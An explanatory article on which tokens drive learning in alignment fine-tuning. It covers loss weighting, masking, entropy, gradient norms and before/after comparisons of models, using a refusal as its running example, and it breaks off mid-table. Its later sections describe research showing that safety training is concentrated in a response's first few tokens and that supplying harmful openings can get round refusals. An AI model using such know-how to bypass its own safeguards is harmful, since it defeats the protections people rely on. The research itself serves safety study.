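# Which tokens carry the learning signal in alignment fine-tuning

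## What fine-tuning does to each token

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a fairly small set of examples, after the model has learned to predict text in general from a very large set. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it for alignment, which means shaping which requests the assistant refuses, which kinds of answer it favours and what values its answers express. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. Each token in a training response adds its own term to that loss.

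Tokens contribute very unequally to the fine-tuning update. It is not yet known whether the updates that change refusals, preferences and values are concentrated at a few token positions, or whether the model is most uncertain at those positions. If safety training works mainly through a few tokens, a little later training might undo it, but developers might also get the same result from much less text. Auditors would have a better idea of where in a training set to look for the cause of an unwanted behavior.

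For example, a user asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the training data contains the refusal "I can't help with that." The reply has six tokens, counting "can't" as one and the full stop as another. The probabilities below are invented but plausible for a model before safety training. Each is the model's probability for one token, given the request and the earlier tokens in the reply.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
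|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| can't | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Once a sentence has begun "I can't", the tokens in the last four positions are mostly predictable from ordinary English, and a model needs no safety training to produce them. The first two positions are harder to predict, because the reply could as easily have begun with "You" or "To", and "I" could have led to "I can" or "I'll".

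### Loss, weights and masks

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. With natural logarithms, a token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the sum of the surprisals over all positions, or their average, as in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026). For the refusal, the average is 0.41 and the sum is 2.48, with "I" and "can't" making up 84% of the sum.

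This kind of training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the correct preceding tokens, whatever it would have written itself. The loss at "help" is therefore calculated given "I can't", even if the model on its own would have written "I can" and explained how to get into the account.

Training then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters alters the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each token contributes a push of its own. A developer can scale that push by giving the token a weight $w_t$:

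$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \cdot \bigl(-\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $N$ the number of response tokens. In standard practice every weight is 1, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (November 2026) still describes it that way. This default makes sense because, as *VCORE* (2025) points out, equal weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole population of texts. But the same paper argues for unequal weights, because many predictions are either trivially easy or hopelessly ambiguous, and because model-written training text often contains mistakes that equal weighting also teaches.

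The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by the token weights they allow. Some use only 0 and 1, some use any positive number, and some use negative numbers, which push the model away from a token. Shen, Qin and colleagues expect graded weights to have more potential than simply keeping or dropping each token, but to tolerate less error, because a noisy estimate of a token's importance goes straight into the update.

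Even when all tokens in a response have equal weight, the way the loss is averaged affects how much each token counts. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives more weight to tokens in shorter responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the general text-prediction stage, gives a reinforcement learning example with one response of four tokens and another of seven. With this method, the gradient at each token is 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one, while a single average over all eleven tokens makes them equal. Refusals are often shorter than helpful answers, so the averaging method can matter for safety data.

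A weight of zero is a loss mask. Lambert notes that developers routinely mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict users' questions. In a conversation with several turns, they train either on all the assistant's replies or only on the last one. Masking a token removes only its own loss. The token remains as context for later tokens, and their losses still send gradients through the model's processing of it, as *EKLAV* (2026) shows for masked reasoning steps. Masking also does not save all of the computation, because the model must still process the masked tokens to predict what follows them. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) describes this limit for masks scattered through a response.

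### How each kind of training assigns a signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the loss above to example responses. At each position, the target is the token that appears in the example, and that token's contribution to the update depends on how far the model's prediction was from the target.

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO, the best-known method, computes this loss directly from the probabilities of the two whole responses. The label doesn't identify which words made a response better, and each token receives its signal through the response's total probability.

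In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a score determines whether training makes them more or less likely. Lambert describes two ways of assigning credit to tokens. In the simpler one, every token receives the same advantage, a number that measures how much better the response scored than a baseline such as the average. If a refusal scores well, for example, "with" gets as much credit as "can't". In the other, a learned estimate of how well the response is going gives each token its own advantage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the score, often uses the simpler method.

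On-policy distillation is a newer method with a much denser signal. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a teacher model grades every token by the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for it. If the teacher gives "can't" a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.25, the token receives a positive signal of 1.28. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models trained partly with a multi-teacher version of this method.

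*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning that scores whole responses supplies about one bit per response. With responses of a thousand tokens or more, reinforcement learning therefore supplies about a thousand times less information per token. This rough estimate doesn't show which tokens the signal ends up changing.

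Much of the experimental work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable component to a model's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weight matrix $W$ and added the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$ (usually with a scaling factor) and only $A$ and $B$ change. $B$ starts at zero, so the addition has no effect on the model when training begins. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns contains about 151 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA addition to it contains 24,576. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

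Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind when the data exceed LoRA's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, it matched full fine-tuning even at the lowest rank. LoRA limits how the parameters can change but does not alter the loss or select tokens, so LoRA results are still informative about which tokens matter.

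### Entropy, surprisal and divergence

Surprisal depends on the token that appeared. Entropy depends only on the prediction, and measures how spread out it is over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Suppose that after "I" the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "can", 0.25 to "can't" and 0.25 to "'ll". The entropy is 1.04 whichever token comes next, but the surprisal is 1.39 if that token is "can't" and 0.69 if it is "can".

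Entropy and surprisal can differ sharply. Suppose that after "I can't help with" the model assigns probability 0.98 to "that" and 0.02 to "this". Entropy is only 0.10, but if the training text contains "this", surprisal is 3.91, the largest value in the example. When a model writes its own text, average surprisal and entropy match because the tokens are drawn from the model's own predictions, provided nothing alters how it samples them. On text from other sources they may not match, and surprisal can be high even where entropy is low.

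Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy at more than a million token positions in text that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. These figures concern reasoning, but the refusal has the same pattern of many low-entropy positions and a few high-entropy ones.

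To find out what training changed, researchers compare two predictions for the same position, one from the model before training ($P$) and one from the model after it ($Q$). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from $P$, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the predictions agree, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the two models. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each prediction with the midpoint between them:

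$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Suppose safety training changes the prediction after "I" to 0.90 for "can't" and 0.05 for each of the other two tokens. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 1.23, and in the other direction it is 0.96. The JS divergence, which is symmetric and has a maximum of log 2 (about 0.69), is 0.24.

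The Qwen team at Alibaba preferred JS in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) for these reasons and because researchers often store only the most likely tokens at each position. KL may then be undefined when a token is on one model's list but not the other's. JS runs from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms, as in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of medical models. That study applies the formula to word counts pooled over all of a model's responses, so its result shows that the overall vocabulary changed but not at which positions.

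### Four meanings of "carrying the signal"

A researcher who writes that some token carries the learning signal may mean any of four things, each with its own test.

The gradient test measures the size of the parameter change that the token's loss would produce alone. This size, the per-token gradient norm, depends on the gap between the prediction and the token that appeared. Gradients from different tokens can cancel when added. In *The Geometry of Learning* (2026), the combined contribution of all tokens to one part of the gradient was only 6 to 9% as large as the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. The tokens need not have been mostly in conflict for this to happen, since 200 equal contributions at right angles to one another would give 7%. Either way, a large gradient at one token is weak evidence of a large net effect.

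A second approach, the shift test, runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and measures how much their predictions differ at each position. It doesn't use the training loss, and the text can be new. Because all positions share the same parameters, training on one token changes predictions at others, including in sentences that weren't in the training data. A large shift therefore shows where learning had an effect, but the cause may be elsewhere.

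The outcome test examines how changing a token affects the rest of the response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces a single token in a correct solution and checks whether the answer is still right. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" leaves the answer right, so "calculate" is not critical. "Consider" is critical because replacing it with "break" leads to a wrong answer. *Sparse but Critical* uses a related method, replacing some of the original model's tokens with the trained model's, and the reverse, to measure the change in accuracy. To apply the outcome test to the refusal, one would replace "can't" with "can" and read what the model writes next.

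The removal test masks the token's loss, trains again and compares the two models. Wang and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning on mathematics, keeping the updates from the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and masking the rest. Of the four tests this comes closest to asking what caused the learning, and it is also the most expensive and the easiest to get wrong. If a fifth of the tokens remain, dividing their summed loss by the number kept makes each one count five times as much as dividing by the original number, so the experiment may change the strength of training along with the choice of tokens. (Adam, the usual optimiser, absorbs much of a constant factor like this, but not its effect on the balance with other terms in the loss.)

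Removal tests also need a random subset of tokens for comparison. *NAT* proves that dropping tokens at random, and scaling up the remaining ones to compensate, leaves the expected gradient unchanged, though noisier. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), another study of reasoning, the gradient from a random fifth of the tokens had the steadiest agreement with the full gradient throughout training. So if training on a selected fifth works as well as training on all the tokens, that is little evidence that the selected tokens matter more, unless they also beat a random fifth.

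A token can pass one test and fail another. Suppose that after "I" a model gives "can't" and "cannot" a probability of 0.5 each, and that every refusal in the training data uses "cannot". The surprisal of "cannot" is initially 0.69, which gives a substantial gradient. If training moves all the probability to "cannot", the JS divergence is 0.22, nearly as large as the 0.24 for the change from mostly complying to mostly refusing. The token therefore passes the gradient and shift tests, but it fails the outcome test because the model refuses with either word.

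If a model already refuses a request and gives "can't" a probability of 0.999, more training on the same refusal produces almost no gradient at that token and barely changes the model's prediction there. Forcing the model to begin with "I can" may still turn the refusal into compliance.

Similar mismatches occur in real reasoning data. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where either "company" or "company's" is plausible, so entropy is high, but the choice doesn't matter. Its method uses entropy only to find candidate tokens, then substitutes other tokens and generates the rest of the response to see which candidates matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning, so selecting by entropy would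 mostly select other tokens.

The removal test can also give a different result from the outcome test. For example, the refusals in the training data might continue after "can't" with "because reading someone's mail without permission is illegal". If the loss at "can't" is masked, the later tokens still train the model on the language of refusing, and because the parameters are shared, this might make it more likely to refuse in the first place. It might also have very little effect, since under teacher forcing the model is trained on those words only with "can't" already in the context. Finding out which happens takes a second training run, because swapping the token in a finished response doesn't test the effect of training.

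## How the size of a token's gradient depends on the prediction

The push that a token gives to a model's parameters depends mainly on the probability the model had assigned to that token. To see why, it helps to look at how a model arrives at its probabilities. At each position it first produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

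$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the training text contains the token $y$ at this position, the loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising $z_y$ lowers the first term one for one. Raising any logit $z_v$ increases the second term at a rate of $p_v$. The derivative for each logit is therefore

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. The gradient is thus the prediction minus the "one-hot" target, a list with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Its components add up to zero, so, as Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out, a training step moves probability from some tokens to others.

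In the refusal example, the model gave "can", "can't" and "'ll" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 after "I". If the next token in the text is "can't", the gradient with respect to their logits is (0.50, −0.75, 0.25). A step in the opposite direction raises the logit of "can't" and lowers the other two, with "can" falling twice as much as "'ll".

The size of this gradient, its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared components:

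$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_v p_v^2$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot target. The last sum is the chance that two independent draws from the prediction give the same token. It is close to 1 when one token dominates and close to 0 when the prediction is spread over many tokens. For "can't", the norm is 0.94.

Two predictions over a vocabulary of only three tokens show how the norm behaves:

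| Prediction | Entropy | Probability of the token that appears | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

The smallest and largest gradients both occur at the low-entropy position. The gradient norm approaches its upper limit of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, as the model becomes certain of one token when the text contains another.

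### When entropy predicts gradient size

If the model writes the training text itself, unlikely tokens rarely appear. Weighting each possible token by its own probability gives the average squared norm:

$$\sum_y p_y \Bigl(1 - 2p_y + \sum_v p_v^2\Bigr) = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

This is 0.04 for the first prediction in the table and 0.62 for the second, about 16 times larger. So on the model's own text, uncertain positions produce larger gradients on average. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and writes it as $1 - e^{-H_2}$, where $H_2 = -\log \sum_v p_v^2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2.

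$H_2$ usually rises and falls with ordinary entropy $H$ but is never larger than it. The average squared norm is therefore at most $1 - e^{-H}$, a limit that *ResT* (2025) uses in its analysis of models that call software tools. This limit forces the average squared norm to be small when entropy is low, but the norm isn't always large when entropy is high. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.7 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.3 equally. The entropy is 2.68, nearly four times that of a fair coin flip, but the average squared norm is almost the same, at 0.51 compared with 0.50.

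The relation also holds only on average, as *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) states. At the position with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), one of the two unlikely tokens appears in 2% of draws, and those draws account for over 98% of the average squared norm.

Reinforcement learning therefore corrects confident mistakes slowly. *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for models that answer questions about images and video, where a confidently wrong answer produces almost no gradient. The same problem applies to refusals. Suppose a model should refuse a request but, after "I", gives "can" a probability of 0.98 and "can't" and "'ll" 0.01 each. In reinforcement learning it will nearly always write "can", and even if the response scores badly, the gradient at that token has a norm of only 0.02, multiplied by the advantage. Supervised training on a written refusal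 makes "can't" the target instead, which gives a gradient norm of 1.39.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct this imbalance. Wang, Liu and colleagues give confident steps more weight and uncertain steps less, and report gains on three tasks in which a model acts over many steps. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* did roughly the reverse, training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and also worked.

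In training on text from another source, such as refusals written by people or by another model, the average squared norm depends on how often the text departs from the model's prediction. Entropy doesn't measure this. If one of the unlikely tokens appeared a third of the time at the low-entropy position in the table, the average there would be 0.65, above the 0.62 for the uncertain position on the model's own text. Choosing tokens by entropy could then leave out the positions where the model is confidently wrong, which may be the ones a developer most wants to change.

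### From logits to parameters

The calculation so far covers only the logits, but training changes parameters throughout the model. The chain rule gives the gradient for those parameters by multiplying $p - e_y$ by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each parameter affects each logit. The Jacobian differs from position to position, so a small gradient at the logits could in principle still produce a large gradient in the parameters.

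Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, studied this link in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They first show that, for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p_y) \;\le\; \lVert p - e_y \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$$

The norm reaches the lower limit when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens, and the upper limit when one of them has all of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lower factor is practically 1. So once we know the probability of the token in the text, the rest of the prediction can raise the norm by at most 41%, and entropy adds little information about gradient size.

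Yang and colleagues then extend the limits backwards through the model, assuming that each layer scales the gradient by a factor within fixed bounds. Both limits are still proportional to $1 - p_y$, but they can be very far apart. If each of 30 layers could multiply the gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the upper limit would grow by a factor of about 400 relative to the lower one. The proof also applies only to gradients with respect to the model's internal activations, not its parameters.

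Yang and colleagues' measurement is therefore the stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying. They used GRPO, a common form of RLVR that samples several responses to each question and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. They sorted the tokens into four probability bands and found that the norm of the gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p_y$. *ConfPO* (2025) also found a strong negative correlation between probability and gradient norm in preference data, with a long tail of large gradients.

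Yang and colleagues also tested whether the large gradients dominate the combined update. They applied one update using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, and another using only tokens above 0.75. The first changed probabilities across all four bands in nearly the same pattern as an update on every token, while the second produced a very different pattern. The probabilities of the high-probability tokens even changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them. In a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens in well-scored responses became more likely, although the training signal was meant to raise the probability of all of them.

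The paper offers two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p_y + (1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used for the puzzles, a token with a probability near 0 keeps 70% of its advantage and a token with a probability near 1 keeps all of it. Lopti splits each update in two, first training on tokens with a probability of up to 0.5 and then on the rest. If the first step wrongly lowers the probability of a token in a good response, the second step can correct the error because that token now has a larger gradient. Reversing the order gave worse results than ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data.

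On the puzzles, with a 3-billion-parameter model, Advantage Reweighting improved on ordinary GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5% and the two together by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On one training set, average accuracy over the benchmarks rose from 38.98% to 40.01% with reweighting and to 39.59% with Lopti. On another, it rose from 39.83% to 41.09% with reweighting and to 40.66% with Lopti. All the experiments used the same random seed, so differences of about a point could be partly chance. Reweighting also needed careful tuning, and on the puzzles a value of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than no reweighting.

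In another test on the puzzles, Yang and colleagues masked the high-probability tokens, and performance fell substantially, even though those tokens have small gradients and little influence on the direction of a normal update.

### How reinforcement learning rescales the gradient

In reinforcement learning, the prediction is only one factor in the update. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses this fact to explain why choosing tokens by entropy works and why its benefit is limited.

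Lv and colleagues prove that, as the probability of the sampled token approaches 1, the ratio between the logarithm of the gradient norm at the logits and the logarithm of the entropy also approaches 1. Most tokens in a model's own responses have a probability close to 1, and within single responses they found a nearly straight-line relation between gradient norm and entropy on logarithmic axes. However, the ratio approaches 1 slowly. If all the remaining probability is on one other token, the ratio is still 1.48 at a probability of 0.99, and 1.21 at 0.999999. The proof doesn't cover the case that produces the largest gradients, in which an unlikely token appears where the model puts most of its probability on another token.

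Between responses the relation breaks down, because the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient:

$$\omega_t = r_t A_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{not clipped}] + \beta\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{p(y_t)} - 1\right)$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, and $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Each part of the coefficient can separate entropy from the real update:

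- The advantage differs between responses. If one of 16 responses to a question is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage 15 times as large as that of each wrong response, with the opposite sign. Two tokens with the same entropy then receive very different pushes.
- Clipping sets the first term to zero once a token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. A high-entropy token may therefore have no gradient from the reward.
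- The last term pulls the model back towards a reference model, usually the one from before reinforcement learning, with a strength set by $\beta$. Some algorithms leave it out.

GMTS (gradient magnitude-based token selection) scores each token by its entropy multiplied by the size of $\omega_t$, and trains on the top fifth. Lv and colleagues tested it on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions. In mathematics, across five combinations of model and algorithm, models trained with GMTS scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than those trained on the top fifth by entropy alone, and 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on all tokens. They did not compare it with a random fifth, so the results are better evidence that GMTS selects tokens better than entropy does than that the selected tokens are especially important.

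They also trained on the tokens with the lowest scores. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model scored 13.03% before training.

| Tokens used in training | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by GMTS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.06 | 41.06 |
| Top 20% | 40.01 | 41.56 |
| Top 10% | 37.93 | 40.89 |
| Bottom 90% | 39.29 | 38.01 |
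| Bottom 80% | 35.81 | 34.73 |

Training on only the top tenth of tokens by GMTS score produced almost the whole improvement, but training on only the bottom 80% still produced about three quarters of it. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the learning can't be divided between the two groups. The model can evidently learn much of the same thing from small gradients as from large ones.

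The experiment shows that the small gradients point in a useful direction, not that they make up three quarters of an ordinary update. Adam divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradient, so training on small gradients alone still takes steps of about the normal size. In an ordinary update, the large gradients may outweigh the small ones, which is the problem Yang and colleagues set out to fix.

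### Size and direction

Gradients add up as vectors, so their directions matter as much as their sizes. Suppose one token has a gradient of size 1.39 and a thousand others have gradients of size 0.02. If the thousand all point the same way, their sum has size 20 and outweighs the single large one. If they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has size only 0.63. If half point one way and half point the opposite way, their sum is zero.

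Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, work out what this means for a single token in reinforcement learning. After one small step on a batch of $N$ tokens with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Bigl(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Bigr)$$

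where $g_j$ is the gradient of that log-probability. The first term is the token's own push. The second comes from all the other tokens, and the inner product $\langle g_j, g_k \rangle$ is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other.

The second term is often the larger one. Cheng and colleagues measured every token's probability before and after individual GRPO steps and found that nearly half had moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. This largely stopped when they trained only on successful responses. They trace the effect mainly to pairs of identical tokens that the model had predicted with low confidence, because these have large gradients that point in similar directions. When such a token appears in both a correct and an incorrect response, the two updates oppose each other.

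*DaGRPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a token that follows identical text in a correct and an incorrect response. The combined gradient is close to zero if the two advantages, adjusted for response length, are similar in size. *DaGRPO* treats the conflict between the two gradients as a source of instability, but Cheng and colleagues think it helps, because it cancels the signal on wording that good and bad answers share and leaves it on words more specific to the good ones. In support, they found that ordinary GRPO put less of its update into formatting and more into reasoning words than training on successful responses alone did. They also found that the tokens GRPO made more likely led to correct answers more often than those it made less likely.

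When two responses share an opening, DPO's gradients for those tokens cancel exactly, because identical tokens after identical text contribute equal terms to both sides of the comparison. If the preferred and rejected responses both begin "I can't help with that, but", those words receive no training signal, however low the probability the model assigns them.

A token's usefulness to an update can be estimated more directly by comparing its gradient with the direction in which training should go. *VCORE* does this for supervised training on long worked solutions. It scores each token by the inner product

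$$s_t = \langle \nabla L, \nabla \ell_t \rangle$$

where $\ell_t$ is the token's loss and $L$ is the average loss over all training texts. If the score is positive, a small step that lowers this token's loss also lowers the overall loss. A large gradient at right angles to the overall direction scores zero, and a large gradient that opposes it scores well below zero.

Calculating a separate gradient for every token would be far too slow. *VCORE* instead computes one gradient on a second batch of training text and moves the model a tiny step in the direction that lowers that batch's loss. The drop in each token's own loss is an estimate of its score, $s_t$. The method then weights each token in proportion to $e^{\tau s_t}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Concentrating on a few tokens makes updates more erratic, so it also scales down the loss to keep the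 variance of the updates close to that of ordinary training. Without this correction, the loss sometimes spiked.

Averaged over four models and over tests inside and outside the training subject, *VCORE* scored 31.03%, against 28.97% for ordinary supervised training and 28.78% for training on a fifth of the tokens chosen almost entirely at random. The advantage over ordinary training was clear for three of the models but almost absent for Qwen3-8B. Outside the training subject, a simpler method that lowers the weight of unlikely tokens did better than *VCORE* on the two largest models, reaching 49.57% against 45.93% on Qwen3-32B. *VCORE* also benefited from tuning, since its results use the best of four settings for each model and subject. These results, which all concern reasoning, therefore support direction over size less strongly than the theory does.

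The score also depends on which texts define the overall direction. If refusals make up 1% of a mixed training set, that direction mostly reflects the other 99%, and the tokens that teach refusal could receive low or negative scores. A developer interested in refusals would need to calculate the reference gradient from refusals.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower reference of this kind for preference training. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response that differs from the preferred one, including correct facts and calculations. *GAW-PO* compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient over all preferred responses. If raising the token's probability would also make preferred text more likely, it penalises the token less.

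Surprising tokens have larger gradients, so simply adding up the gradients of a preferred response would give a direction set by its few most surprising tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore divide each token's gradient by $2(1 - p_y)$, the sum of the absolute values of its components at the logits, so that confidently predicted and surprising tokens count about equally.

On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on about 209,000 preference pairs, *GAW-PO* scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, none of which measures refusals or values. When the researchers weakened the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point, DPO's results fell sharply while *GAW-PO*'s kept improving. Some of this difference may be unrelated to direction, because the formula gives every rejected token a weight between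 0.27 and 0.73, where DPO uses 1. It therefore roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it.

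## Comparing models before and after training

A token's gradient describes its contribution to a single training update, but the finished model may have changed most in places where no single update had a large effect. The shift test measures the total change by running the models from before and after training on the same text and comparing their predictions at each position. Because the text is the same, any difference comes from training rather than from the models having generated different text earlier.

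### The choice of text and measure

The comparison can only reveal changes in situations that the text contains. In the refusal "I can't help with that.", the shift is close to zero after "I can't" because the remaining words are predictable even without safety training. Safety training may still have changed the model's predictions at later positions in other texts. If the text began "Sure, first find out which" and went on to explain how to get into the neighbour's email, the two models' predictions might still differ at the twentieth token, because the safety-trained model might be more likely to stop and refuse.

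Researchers compare the two models on different kinds of text. Responses from the trained model show what the original model would have to change to imitate it, and responses from the original model show where the trained model would have chosen different tokens. In safety studies, researchers often use a third model's harmful answers, which a safety-trained model would rarely write itself.

The share of tokens counted as "changed" also depends on the measure, so a reported share means little unless the measure is stated. The simplest measure is whether both models rank the same token first. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before training and 0.49 and 0.51 after it. The top token has changed, although the JS divergence is only 0.0002. If the probabilities go from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.99 and 0.01, the top token is the same but the JS divergence is 0.08. Counting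 every position with a JS divergence above 0.01 would instead classify the first case as unchanged and the second as changed.

### Style words and early positions

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues made an early and influential comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They gave 1,000 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the assistant Meta built from the base model Llama-2-7B, and had it answer with its most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). They then checked how highly the base model ranked each of those tokens. The base model ranked 77.7% first and another 14.5% second or third. Two other pairs of base and assistant models, where the assistant had only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results. Across the three pairs, only about 5 to 8% of tokens ranked fourth or lower.

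The largest shifts were mostly in tokens that convey style, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or caution, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words shifted much less. In one response, the base model already ranked the key answer, "Chihuahua", first. The shift also shrank as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token, the assistant's chosen tokens had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions.

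Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that alignment mainly teaches a model which style to answer in and adds little knowledge. They also showed that a base model with instructions and three example answers in its prompt matched or beat some aligned models on their evaluation.

The measurements are weaker evidence about later positions than they may appear. By the hundredth token, the base model has a long stretch of the assistant's prose to continue and can pick up the style from it. A small shift there shows that the base model can continue in that style, but not that it would have produced the style without the preceding text. Ranks also don't reflect any increase in the probability of a token that was already first. A small share of tokens can also determine what a response does. For example, 7% of a 300-token reply is 21 tokens,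 and one of them, such as "cannot", may make the reply a refusal.

### Safety training and the opening of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied refusals. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI safety benchmark and generated a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed. They then fed these answers to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and to the safety-trained version of each. In both families, the KL divergence between the two versions was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. One likely reason is that training data almost never shows a response that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal.

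This shift test does not measure whether the early tokens affect how harmful a response is, so Qi and colleagues tested that separately. The safety-trained models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers gave such openings to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

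| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B (%) | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
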